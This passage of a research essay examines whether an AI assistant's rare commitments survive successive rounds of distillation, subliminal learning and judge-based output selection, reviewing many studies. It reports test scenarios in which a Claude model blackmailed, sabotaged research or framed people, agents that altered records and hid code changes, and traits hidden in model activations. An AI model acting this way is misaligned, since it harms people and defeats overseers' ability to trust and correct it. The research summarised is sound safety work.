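The growth came from combining carried weights with a preference for the newest answers. Carrying weights forward wasn't enough on its own, since Roe and colleagues also finetuned a single model on its own documents round after round without restarting, and found no growth.

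For the family assistant, the encouraging result comes from plain finetuning. Given enough examples, bliss held steady for at least 20 rounds, so a similar habit, such as a warm tone or a readiness to ask how someone is coping, could plausibly last for ten. But the planted examples all displayed the trait, and the test questions made it easy to express. Only one in 20,000 conversations gives the child-at-risk exception a similar chance to appear.

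The steep rise between 14 and 18 examples of hopelessness is also worrying for a rare commitment. Those examples made up the entire planting set, with nothing to contradict them, yet a slightly smaller set left almost no trace. A student with two or three examples of the exception among 50,000 conversations may fall below a similar threshold, though no one has measured where it would be.

Preference training with carried weights offers even less. Roe and colleagues used between 40 and 160 response pairs per round. If those pairs came from the family's conversations, the chance that even one of 160 involved a child at risk would be under 1%. The method would strengthen whatever most consistently separates the newest assistant's answers from the initial model's, and for this assistant that might well be its firmness about confidences. (Which outputs users or judges prefer is a separate influence,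 and a later section covers it.)

### Owls after ten generations

Vo and colleagues combined the two lines of work by running subliminal learning for ten generations. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 short exchanges, each with an answer praising owls. This teacher produced 30,000 continuations of random number lists. They kept only the continuations made of digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. That student became the next teacher, and they repeated the process to generation ten in three separate lineages, without training any model after the original teacher on text about owls.

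The researchers asked each model 20 questions, three times each, that called for choosing an animal, such as which species a podcast should cover. They counted an answer as expressing the trait if it named an owl. A human rater agreed with this keyword count on all 340 answers checked. Across the three lineages, the original teachers named an owl every time, the first students 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%. The base model named an owl in none of 300 answers.

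Most of the drop came in the first step, when the training data changed from owl talk to numbers. Later losses averaged about 10% of the remaining rate per generation. If that continued, about 7% of answers would name an owl by generation 20. A curve that levels off at 23% fits the data slightly better, although the last measured value is already below that level. Vo and colleagues conclude that ten generations are too few to distinguish a slow decline to zero from a permanent floor. The theorem doesn't settle this either, because it establishes that each step points partly toward the previous model but not how much of the trait the step preserves. Iterated learning theory predicts that a chain restarting from the same base eventually stops depending on its starting point, but not how soon.

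Whether the trait persisted also depended on the teacher, which the averages don't show. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all named owls every time, but the filter kept anywhere from 1.5% to 96.5% of their number lists. One wrote mostly text instead of numbers and left only 444 usable lists, too few to pass on the preference. To check that quantity was the cause, the researchers cut a successful teacher's data down to 444 lists. The rate at which its student named owls fell from 36.7% to 3.9% on an earlier set of questions, close to the base model's 2.5%. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because their teachers had high retention, so their figures describe how a trait declines once it has been passed on and don't estimate how often an arbitrary teacher would pass it on.

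### What a model expresses and what it retains

Alongside the keyword count, Vo and colleagues measured the models' activations. For each question $q$ they took the difference between a model's activations $h$ and the base model's, and computed how far it extended in the direction $\hat{v}$ in which learning to love owls had moved the teachers:

$$\text{probe score} = \hat{v} \cdot \left[\, h(\text{model}, q) - h(\text{base}, q) \,\right]$$

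To avoid circularity, the researchers built the direction for each lineage only from the other two lineages' teachers. By generation ten, the average score was still 57.5% of the teacher's at layer 24 of 28 and 58% at layer 16, though only 47% at layer 8. The decline slowed over the generations. The best-fitting curve falls by about 7% of its value each time the number of generations doubles, which would leave the score at 45% after a hundred generations.

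Every student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers removed that prompt during testing, the tenth-generation students never named an owl, but the probe score stayed positive on every question.

| Pooled over three lineages | Original teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names an owl, default system prompt | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Names an owl, no system prompt | 80% | 1.1% | 0% |
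| Probe score at layer 24, default prompt, as a share of the teacher's | 100% | 71–80% | 57.5% |

With a prompt telling the model that it was ChatGPT, the tenth generation named an owl in 3 of 180 answers.

A positive probe score is weak evidence by itself. A comparison direction built without any owl content also gave positive scores, and so did the lineage in which the preference never got through, as long as the default prompt was in place. So the researchers ran a more demanding test, adding the average difference between a tenth-generation student and the base model to the activations of an untouched base model. At the strongest setting they report, the base model then named an owl in 21% of its answers with the default prompt and 19% without it. The same procedure with the failed lineage or with a control that never had the trait produced no owls at that setting. The tenth-generation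 students had therefore kept something that could produce the preference, even in the condition where they never showed it.

The true rate may be above zero. The result rests on 60 answers from each of three models, and the human rater checked only 15 of the answers given without a system prompt, so the count could have missed preferences expressed in other words. But the drop from the teachers' 80% is too large for missed preferences to explain all of it.

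Someone who depends on the family assistant needs it to make the exception and alert an adult. If the exception declined as the owl preference did, an assistant that first made it in 90% of cases would make it in only about 19% after ten generations, even though the trait had "persisted" by the researchers' measure. If the developer also replaced the system prompt, as a company might when it launches a new product, the exception could disappear from view altogether.

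If the network keeps a direction that can produce the behavior, a developer who knows about it might restore the behavior through modest further training or steering, with less effort than teaching it from scratch. Vo and colleagues didn't test retraining, and their probe required the original teachers, which a developer may no longer have. Using the difference between the students and the base model requires no teacher, but someone has to suspect that the trait is there before testing for it.

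### How far the owl results reach

These studies tested something narrower than whether values survive. Every successful chain of number lists used one small model, low-rank training and a fresh copy of the same base model. A developer who pretrains a new base model for each generation loses that shared starting point. Ordinary language may partly get around this. Vo and colleagues describe work by Aden-Ali and others in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between different kinds of model. The assistant's traits might therefore transfer more widely through conversations than a preference for owls does through number lists. Vo and colleagues list testing this as future work.

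Larger adapters (the added corrections that low-rank training learns) didn't clearly help either. When Vo and colleagues gave them to their teachers, the teachers mentioned owls in most of the replies that were supposed to contain only numbers. The filter discarded those replies, and the first students named owls in 1.7% of their answers or none. It is unclear how much of that failure came from the adapters and how much from the discarded data.

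The larger gap is that these studies tested simple traits that appeared often. Researchers planted a favorite animal or a conspicuous tone, trained until it appeared in nearly every relevant answer, and then measured it with questions that invited it. Nature Asia reported that Cloud and colleagues described the traits in their own work, such as favorite animals and trees, as simplistic and called for research on how more complex ones might transfer. No study here planted a behavior that a model shows in one conversation out of 20,000, or a rule with an exception, and followed it through successive generations of models.

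The assistant's occasional remark about the habit of telling small lies is a little closer to what researchers have tested. It may come from a wider interest in character that affects many of its other answers to moral questions. That interest could persist as bliss did and keep producing the occasional remark even if no training example contained one. The rate of such remarks would still be hard to predict, since no one has checked how a weak tendency, rather than a nearly universal one, changes over ten rounds.

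The persistence results make it plausible that a general concern for children would survive, particularly if it shows in many ordinary conversations and the developer restarts from the same base model. They give much less reason to expect that the assistant would still break a confidence to protect a child at risk.

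## Whether a value is a rare choice or a usual choice in a rare situation

The family assistant's exception for a child at risk is its usual choice in a rare situation, while its remark about the habit of telling small lies is a rare choice in a common situation. When the old model writes both sides of the training conversations, the two behaviors are about equally likely to disappear. If users supply the prompts or the developer reuses a fixed set, each situation keeps coming up at the same rate, and only the model's response can change.

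### Prompts from outside the lineage

Suppose that users' new conversations supply 50,000 prompts in each generation and, as before, a child is at risk in 2.5 of them on average, which leaves 8% of rounds without a case. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the assistant always makes the exception, that one example is enough to teach it, and that the student can't infer it from anything else. A student trained on a round without a case keeps a dangerous secret like any other. When a child is at risk in a later round, that student's silence becomes the training example, so the exception doesn't come back. The chance that a lineage has lost it after $t$ generations is

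$$1 - \left(1 - e^{-2.5}\right)^{t}$$

which is 58% after ten generations. The drift calculation for free-running text gave 65%, so the outside prompts help only a little. After twenty generations they are slightly worse, at 82% against 80%. Under drift, a lineage that has kept a behavior for a long time usually has more examples of it than it started with, but a lineage that depends on users faces the same 8% risk in every round.

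If a developer reuses the same 50,000 prompts for every generation, the risk of leaving out a rare situation arises only once, when the prompts are chosen. If the set includes a prompt involving a child at risk, every generation is trained on that case.

None of this helps preserve the remark about small lies. About 225 of the 50,000 prompts are ordinary moral questions, and the remark appears in 1% of the answers to them, or 2.25 times per round on average. Because the remark is rare even though the questions are common, its frequency drifts no matter who asks.

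| Source of the prompts | Exception lost within ten generations | Remark lost within ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model | 65% | 68% |
| New user conversations each round | 58% | 68% |
| The same 50,000 prompts each round | 8% | 68% |
| New conversations, a child at risk in 1 of 500 | practically 0% | 68% |

Low temperature makes the remark rarer in every round, but it makes the model follow the exception more often. When a child is at risk, alerting an adult is the more likely response, so ten generations at a temperature of 0.9 raise its frequency from 90% of those cases to 99.8%.

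The 58% figure depends heavily on the assumption that one example is enough for a student to learn the exception. If a student needs two, perhaps because it treats a single example as an error, 29% of rounds provide too few and 97% of lineages lose the exception within ten generations. At these numbers, how a student learns from a few examples matters more than whether it receives any.

### Asking about the situation on purpose

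A developer can also make the situation more common in the prompts. If a child is at risk in 1 of 500 prompts, each round contains about 100 such cases, and even a student that needs fifty examples will almost always get them. The developer only has to write the prompts, because the current model supplies the answers as long as it still makes the exception.

The response rate can still drift, but not far. Suppose the assistant makes the exception 90% of the time and each student copies the rate in its 100 examples. After ten generations the average rate across lineages is still 90%, and a single lineage is typically within about 10 points of that. By then about one lineage in six makes the exception every time, because drift tends to remove uncommon responses and the uncommon response in this situation is silence.

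A hundred prompts for one commitment make up 0.2% of the training set, so forty commitments would take up 8%. The developer would also want prompts with ordinary confidences that look similar, or a student model might learn to alert adults too readily. Adding prompts uses little of the training set but, like adding finished demonstrations, works only for commitments that someone has thought to list.

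Even for listed commitments, the training method matters. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) studied a method in which the student writes its own answers and training moves its probabilities at each token toward the teacher's. The researchers gave a teacher 809 questions and answers about events of 2026, after which it answered 85% of the questions correctly. The student was then trained with this teacher on the same questions, and its accuracy went from 11% to 10%.

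The cause appears to be the direction in which the method compares the two models. Where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the next token $v$, there are two common measures of the gap between them:

$$\text{forward} = \sum_v P_T(v)\log\frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_v P_S(v)\log\frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)}$$

The forward measure weights each token by its probability under the teacher, and the reverse measure by its probability under the student. On-policy distillation normally uses the reverse measure, which gives little weight to a correct answer that the student would almost never produce. Suppose the choice is a single token with two options, and the teacher alerts an adult with a probability of 90% and the student with a probability of 0.1%. Training on the forward measure then pushes the student toward alerting about a hundred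 times as hard as training on the reverse measure. A developer using the reverse measure could therefore include all the right prompts and still pass on very little of the teacher's behavior.

### Facts that must be seen and skills that extend

If nobody has listed a commitment, a student has to infer the behavior from related conversations. Tang and Yang's main experiment is the closest available test of when students do this, because it distinguishes between what a student can infer and what it can't.

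They created 25 lookup tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model had to learn each entry individually. They taught the starting student 20 of the tables and how to apply several in a chain, with each step using the previous result. One teacher had also learned the other five tables. Another had learned only the student's 20 tables but could solve branching problems, which require working out separate parts and combining them later.

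After distillation with the reverse measure, averaged over four models, students of the branching teacher solved 79% of problems whose shape appeared in neither the teacher's training nor their own, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the teacher with more tables answered 13% of single lookups in the five new tables and almost none of the problems that chained these lookups together. Switching to the forward measure raised accuracy on single lookups from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another.

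One student that had learned the new tables but not branching recalled every table entry correctly on a branching problem, then worked from left to right as if the problem were a chain. An assistant that knew only how to keep confidences would fail in roughly the same way if it met a child at risk, by applying its familiar routine where that routine was wrong.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) offers similar evidence. Student models trained on worked solutions that ended in wrong answers, then attempted the same problems. One 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 13% to 35%, while a copy trained on correct solutions reached 36%. The students seem to have learned the form of the reasoning but not the errors.

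By analogy, the child-at-risk exception is partly a skill, since someone who understands why people keep confidences and why children need protection can combine the two. Other parts are more like entries in a lookup table, such as which adult to alert and how strong the suspicion should be. A student might remain generally ready to speak up but lose those details. The analogy is limited because lookup tables are artificial and there is little evidence of skill transfer in natural language. Distillation on competition mathematics raised accuracy from 17% to 24%, a gain of 13 problems out of 201, but students of the teacher with the 2026 facts also gained four problems.

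### What distilled students leave behind

*Teacher's pet* (2021) found that distilling an image classifier lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on the ten rarest classes of one dataset, even though overall accuracy improved. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the ten classes with the worst results lost about 3 points. In *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, Wang, Narasimhan and Zhou (2022) reduced these losses by training students to do well on their weakest class. Their method, like targeted prompts, requires a list of the classes.

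Language models show a similar pattern with facts. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) sorted factual questions by how confident a 7-billion-parameter teacher was about the first token of the answer. A 1-billion-parameter model, trained on ordinary text without distillation, had learned 67% of the facts in the most confident fifth and 5% in the least confident fifth. The researchers then continued its training on a smaller, curated collection of text. For the facts the teacher was least confident about, adding distillation cut the push toward the correct answer by about half, compared with training on the text alone.

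In that stage of training, neither measure improved factual recall over plain text. This seems to conflict with Tang and Yang's success with the forward measure, but their teacher had learned its tables perfectly. A student can't learn something from a teacher's probabilities if the teacher is uncertain about it, and a model may well be most uncertain about the values it seldom has to apply.

Distillation can also narrow a model's choices without removing any of them. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared 284 runs of a coding assistant with 498 runs of a student trained on that assistant's work. The student used every type of action its teacher used, but less evenly, with an entropy 0.41 bits lower. This comparison covers only one round of distillation with one pair of models. If the narrowing repeated in later rounds, rare choices would become rarer.

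Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, gives the general reason for such gaps. Distillation constrains a student only on the prompts the developer uses and the outputs the method compares, so two models can agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. Wang lists rare modes and the boundary between proper and improper refusals among the things students lose.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this kind of loss to remove abilities from models. Their goal was to remove dangerous abilities, but they tested the method on harmless ones. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then used three standard methods to suppress its Korean. A little further training on Korean text quickly restored it. But when they trained a new, randomly initialized network to imitate the suppressed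 model, the new network learned English and was much slower to pick up Korean from further training, in some cases about as slow as a model that had never seen any Korean.

They also tested the original weights more strictly by training the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to those of a model trained only on English. It still relearned Korean quickly. The ability had remained in the original weights, but training a new network on the model's outputs did not transfer it. Adding random noise to the old weights before distillation gave intermediate results, and more noise made the lost ability harder to recover.

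If the family assistant stops making the exception, a successor with fresh weights probably won't inherit a hidden version of it. A successor that starts from the old weights might inherit one, consistent with what Vo and colleagues found for owls. The comparison with Lee and colleagues' experiment is imperfect because they actively suppressed Korean, and their student models imitated the suppression. An assistant that still has the exception but hasn't met a child at risk lately could be easier to learn from, since its other answers may reflect the same concern.

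Some abilities pass to students without appearing in the training data. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) describes students that could handle long texts after distillation on only short ones. Its explanation is that a teacher's way of tracking position affects its probabilities even on short texts. A student trained only on sampled text wouldn't see those probabilities.

### Training on reasons

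The most encouraging evidence for reconstruction comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model did something of this kind in 22% of cases. The researchers then finetuned it on different collections of examples.

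| Added training data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar scenarios, the agent declining | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the agent explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma | about 1% |
| The advice data without the final rewriting step | 19% |

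The advice data contained no scenarios like the tests. The users faced the dilemmas, and the model only advised them, without using any tools. That small set still worked as well as a much larger one built to resemble the tests. Most of the effect came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have.

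Kutasov and colleagues also explain the original failures in a way that is relevant to rare situations generally. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so it hardly covered agents that act on their own. They think the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Harmful choices were more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. To test their explanation, they trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced the harmful choices even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The regularization argument also predicts that a model will fall back on its prior when data is scarce, but here the researchers then changed the prior.

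The experiment is limited evidence about a lineage of models. A company was testing its own models on three types of scenario. The rewriting step took the reasons directly from a written document, so the experiment doesn't show that reasons survive when each model learns them only from its predecessor's answers. To avoid blackmail, the model needed to apply a familiar rule in an unfamiliar setting, whereas the child-at-risk exception requires it to break a familiar rule. A later post from Anthropic describes other failures in simulated deployments, including agents that altered records and hid a code change.

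Explanations don't always help, either. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) finetuned a model to detect harmful combinations of images and text, with and without written explanations of each verdict. Adding explanations lowered the score from 74 to 38 on one dataset, where random guessing scores 50, and from 66 to 54 on another, but raised it slightly on a third. A model had generated the explanations, and rewarding sound reasoning during training worked better than imitating them. In both studies, the quality of the explanations seems to have mattered more than whether they were included.

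Models can also generalize too broadly. As *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts, Betley and others found that finetuning a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in many unrelated areas. Training another model to give nineteenth-century names for birds led it to act as if it lived in that century. Similarly, a student model that sees a thousand examples of keeping a confidence for every example of breaking one could learn to keep secrets even when doing so causes harm.

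### Which commitments are most exposed

A rare situation poses little risk of loss when the right response follows from something the model does all the time. Someone might ask the family assistant to help forge a grandmother's signature only once in ten years, but refusing follows from the honesty it shows every day. A student model that has never seen such a request will probably still refuse.

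An exception to a common rule is more likely to be lost, because the student's everyday habits favor the wrong answer. The student is most likely to learn the exception if it learns the reason for the rule. For example, "keep confidences so that people can trust you with their troubles" leaves more room for telling someone that a child is in danger than "keep confidences" does. But the reasons have to appear in the training text, and an assistant that passes a worry to an adult may never state them.

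The other exposed group is considerations that matter only in close cases. Suppose the assistant gives slightly more weight to the wishes of a family member who isn't in the conversation. When everything else is balanced, it sides with that person 55% of the time instead of 50%. A student would need about 400 such cases to distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence, but a round of 50,000 conversations might contain only a handful. Low temperature also distorts these weights. If the consideration raises the probability of a choice from 40% to 45%, it is still the less likely choice, and ten generations at temperature 0.9 reduce its probability to 36%.

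Training on quite different material can also shift these balances. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) finetuned three models on examples of people breaking fairness norms. In dilemmas with strong conflicts, the models began to justify their actions by self-interest instead of safety, although a system prompt could override the change.

Targeted prompts are much less useful here than for the child-at-risk exception. A developer can easily describe a child at risk, but to write a close case they have to know which considerations the assistant weighs and where they balance, and that balance may have moved since the last generation.

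## Whether selecting outputs protects or removes rare values

Most of the experiments so far trained each student on its teacher's unfiltered outputs. Developers usually have a model write more than they need, let people or another model judge the results, and train only on what the judge approves. This selection can protect a lineage from obvious decline. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight small open models for five generations on a shared pool of the models' own unfiltered text. Common words such as "the" and "of" dropped from 211 to 78 per thousand words, and late passages often ran into chains of loosely related words that almost any judge would reject.

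But a judge that can recognize bad prose may give no weight to a rare value, or may select against it. Random filtering made practically no difference in Guo and colleagues' experiment, so the effect of selection depends on what the judge selects for.

### Choosing one answer out of several

In best-of-$K$ selection, the model writes $K$ answers to each prompt and a judge picks one for the training set. Suppose that a certain kind of response has probability $p$. If the judge always prefers it, it gets into the training set whenever at least one of the $K$ answers contains it. All of them lack it with probability $(1-p)^K$. If the judge always rejects it, it gets in only when all $K$ answers contain it. An indifferent judge in effect draws one answer at random. The new frequency is therefore

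$$\text{preferred: } 1-(1-p)^K \qquad\quad \text{indifferent: } p \qquad\quad \text{rejected: } p^K$$

If each student copies the selected frequencies exactly, $t$ rounds of choosing one of $K$ answers have the same effect as choosing once from $K^t$ answers. With four answers per prompt, three generations have the same effect as choosing one answer from 64. The table applies this to three of the family assistant's behaviors.

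| Behavior and starting frequency | Judge | 1 generation | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark about the habit of small lies, 1% | Always prefers it | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| | Always rejects it | 1 in 100 million | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Siding with an absent relative in a close case, 55% | Always prefers it | 95.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| | Always rejects it | 9.2% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
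| Alerting an adult when a child is at risk, 90% | Always prefers it | 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| | Always rejects it | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |

When a judge consistently favors or disfavors the rare remark, the remark either takes over or disappears. A larger training set can't prevent the loss, since even a million selected answers would probably contain no examples after one round of selection against it. A consistent judge also removes the slight tendency to favor an absent relative. If the model does this 55% of the time, it will do it almost always or almost never after a single generation, depending on the judge's preference.

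Low-temperature sampling preserves the assistant's exception to confidentiality when a child is at risk, because telling someone is its usual response in that situation. Selecting outputs with a judge can still remove the exception. If the judge scores how satisfied the person who confided seems, answers in which the assistant kept the secret will score higher, because that person will often be angry that the assistant told someone.

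A judge can remove a value without opposing it. Someone who grades answers for helpfulness and brevity may see no point in a sentence about what lying does to the liar. If the grader overlooks the sentence, the frequency of such sentences drifts as it would without selection. If the grader notices only that the answer has gone off topic, selection works against the sentence as if it were harmful.

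A judge who understands the remark only some of the time can still preserve it. Suppose the judge picks the remark in a share $a$ of the cases where it appears. While the remark is rare, its frequency in the next generation is about $aKp$, so with four answers it holds steady at $a = 1/4$ and grows if $a$ is higher. The threshold is low because a rare remark usually competes with three ordinary answers, and a judge choosing at random would pick it a quarter of the time.

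Best-of-$K$ selection keeps one answer for every prompt, so prompts about rare situations stay in the data. Developers who score whole conversations and keep, say, the best 70% can lose these situations as well as the rare behavior. If every conversation about a child at risk ends badly enough to score in the bottom 30%, the next model will be trained on none of them.

### Judges with mild preferences

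Real judges lean toward some outputs without always choosing them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed this kind of judge in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and the enlarged pictures have gone into a public dataset, so people can select training data without meaning to.

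In their model, each output $x$ has a score $r(x)$, and a judge picks it from $K$ candidates with a probability proportional to its weight, $s(x) = e^{r(x)}$. If the next model trains only on the chosen outputs and learns their frequencies perfectly, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\cdot \text{average of } \frac{K\,s(x)}{s(x) + s(y_1) + \dots + s(y_{K-1})}$$

where $y_1$ to $y_{K-1}$ are the other candidates, which vary from one choice to the next. The multiplier on the right always lies between 0 and $K$.

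Small preferences compound quickly when outputs are selected in every generation. Suppose one of four candidates is selected each time, and a rare response would win 27% of one-to-one comparisons with an ordinary answer. Its frequency is multiplied by about 0.44 each generation, so it falls from 1% to fewer than 3 in a million after ten generations. Even a response that wins 47.5% of those comparisons, a disadvantage few surveys would detect, becomes about half as common after ten generations.

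Ferbach and colleagues prove that the lineage converges on the outputs with the highest score. These outputs keep their original relative proportions, and all lower-scoring outputs disappear. The average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the process depends on differences in score between outputs and gradually removes them. With a very large number of candidates, $t$ rounds match reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard form of preference training, with the penalty for departing from the original model reduced to $1/t$ of its one-round strength.

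Researchers tested the theory on an image model trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500, favoring those that a separate classifier rated as likely airplanes. Within ten rounds the model produced almost nothing but airplanes.

The second experiment is closer to what might happen to a rare value. This time the score was the classifier's confidence in its own verdict, whatever the class, so it wasn't designed to favor any class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some of them. Similarly, a judge who rewards assistants for sounding confident could reduce how often they raise considerations they usually express tentatively.

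Mixing in original data limits the damage. When the researchers trained on one selected image for every two real ones, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average score rose and then leveled off. With the same mix, the remark about small lies would never fall below two-thirds of its original 1%, even if the judge always rejected it. If the judge always preferred it and chose among four answers, the remark would level off at about 21%.

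The floor depends on the share of original data. If a tenth of each training set were original, the floor would be 0.1%. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real images did not protect a model against curators who deliberately chose the wrong outputs.

These calculations also assume that the judge doesn't change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) treats users' tastes as changing along with the model, and lists drifting preferences and collapsing diversity as the risks. A developer who uses the latest assistant as the judge has a similar problem, because an assistant that no longer recognizes the value of a remark won't select it.

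### When the judge can tell right from wrong

Some judges can identify the outputs they are meant to select. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a network on 200,000 examples to calculate small matrices' eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). They then used beam search to generate up to 50 candidate answers per matrix.

| How the answer was chosen | Within 1% of the correct values |
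|---|---|
| The network's single greedy answer | 20.2% |
| The network's own favorite among 50 candidates | 19.2% |
| The best of the 50 candidates | 60.4% |

The network was far better at producing good answers than at recognizing them. A new network trained on its unchecked answers did worse than the original, even with 10 million examples. When a perfect checker discarded the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

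Their theory gives a condition for how good an imperfect checker has to be. Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers in the teacher's output, $\varphi$ the chance that the checker keeps a right answer, and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. For a simple classifier with unlimited data, the student becomes perfectly accurate if

$$w < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\varphi}$$

and perfectly wrong if $w$ is above that value. Rearranging this gives $(1-w)\varphi > w\psi$, which means that among the answers the checker keeps, the right ones must outnumber the wrong ones.

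Suppose the family assistant's exception has weakened until it stays silent in 80% of the cases where a child is at risk. For alerts to outnumber silences in the kept examples, the checker would have to keep alerts more than four times as often as silences. A language model wouldn't show the theorem's sudden jump. Its rate of alerting an adult would roughly match the share of alerts in the kept examples. In both cases, though, a moderately good checker can reverse a loss that is well under way.

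Outside mathematics, such a checker is harder to find. Feng and colleagues also finetuned Llama 2 to summarize news on an eighth of a large dataset, then had it summarize all the articles. Training on the eighth of its summaries closest to those by professional writers produced a better model than training on the entire human-written set. Selecting summaries with a finetuned Llama 3 worked about as well as selecting at random, although Llama 3 writes better summaries. Selecting with Llama 2 itself worked better, apparently because it favored summaries that were easy to learn from.

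Both models selected the texts to which they assigned the highest probability. This is a reasonable way to get clean summaries, but it is close to the worst possible rule for preserving rare responses, which are improbable by definition. Training on the selected texts could improve average accuracy while eliminating rare responses.

### Two judges in a row

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) adds a second selector, the public, to Ferbach and colleagues' model. The Owner, a company, selects from the current model's outputs and trains the next model on the selection. The Public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share and keep, and these join the data for the following round. Each side has fixed tastes, each model learns its data perfectly, and after many rounds synthetic text makes up nearly all of the data.

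They prove that the outcome depends on how far the two sides' favorite outputs overlap.

| Favorites of the Owner and the Public | What survives |
|---|---|
| Identical | Only those shared favorites |
| Partly overlapping | Only the overlap |
| No overlap | The Owner's favorites, narrowed to those the Public likes best |

In each case the other outputs disappear exponentially fast, and full agreement brings no protection for variety.

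The middle row probably describes what happens to the remark about small lies. Suppose the company rates moral advice equally well with or without the remark, while users find it a little tiresome. Answers without it are then favorites of both, so selection removes the remark even though neither side strongly dislikes it.

The company and the person who confided may disagree about the child-at-risk exception, with the company wanting the assistant to speak up and the person wanting silence. By the table's last row, the company would win, but that result is less secure than the others. When there are many candidates, Ferbach and colleagues' formula multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. Two selections in a row multiply it by a factor proportional to $e^{r_O(x)+r_P(x)}$, where the subscripts stand for Owner and Public, and their order makes no difference.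 If the Public's choices fed fully into the next model, the lineage would settle on whatever had the highest combined score, and users who cared strongly enough could remove the exception. Falahati and colleagues' analysis instead sets each new model equal to what the Owner selected, which builds in some of the Owner's advantage.

They also prove that when the two sides' favorites differ, no repeated selection of this kind can have all three of these properties: each side keeps some of the favorites that the other doesn't share, the two sides have equal influence, and the final result doesn't depend on the first model's habits. A developer who wants to keep minority favorites therefore has to accept either unequal influence or a result that still depends on the first model. Someone trying to preserve the first assistant's values might welcome that dependence.

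The experiments add little to the theory. In one, points moved around a plane toward two preferred circles. In the other, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote sentences of a preferred length. The descriptions of the second experiment are inconsistent about which lengths the two sides preferred, so its results for partial and complete disagreement are hard to interpret.

### Whether preference training has already narrowed models

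If selection removes variety this readily, models tuned on human preferences should already show the loss. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' output with their source data in text and code tasks. It found that the output was less varied and that the narrowing was hard to reduce, and it warns that this narrowing can suppress minority opinions. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews many possible causes, including sampling settings, and concludes that studies have most consistently identified post-training as the main one.

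In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers to different questions. Different models also gave very similar answers. For example, most compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

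Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the comparison is too easy, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and a style. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. People have also long compared time to a river, but the paper points out that nobody has measured how varied people's answers would be.

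Their reanalysis shows that rare answers can persist alongside a dominant one. Among 2,150 metaphors from 43 models, 90% used the river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving, followed by many rarer images. In fresh responses from 15 newer models, asking for startling imagery from a poet reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea, though the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise. So some of the narrowing affects what models write by default more than what they can write. A later model trained on those default answers would still learn mostly the river metaphor.

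Neither study isolates preference training as the cause, and Jiang and colleagues say that finding the cause is beyond the scope of their study. Both studies also sampled most of their answers with a nucleus threshold of 0.9, which removes rare continuations by itself.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings and comparisons, with 25 people assessing each item, and checked how well models' scores tracked them. The models included six leading reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. All the models tracked people less well when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed, partly because a correlation shrinks when the items barely differ. But a rare answer can be as good as the usual one, and a reward model's choice between the two is then weak evidence of what people value.

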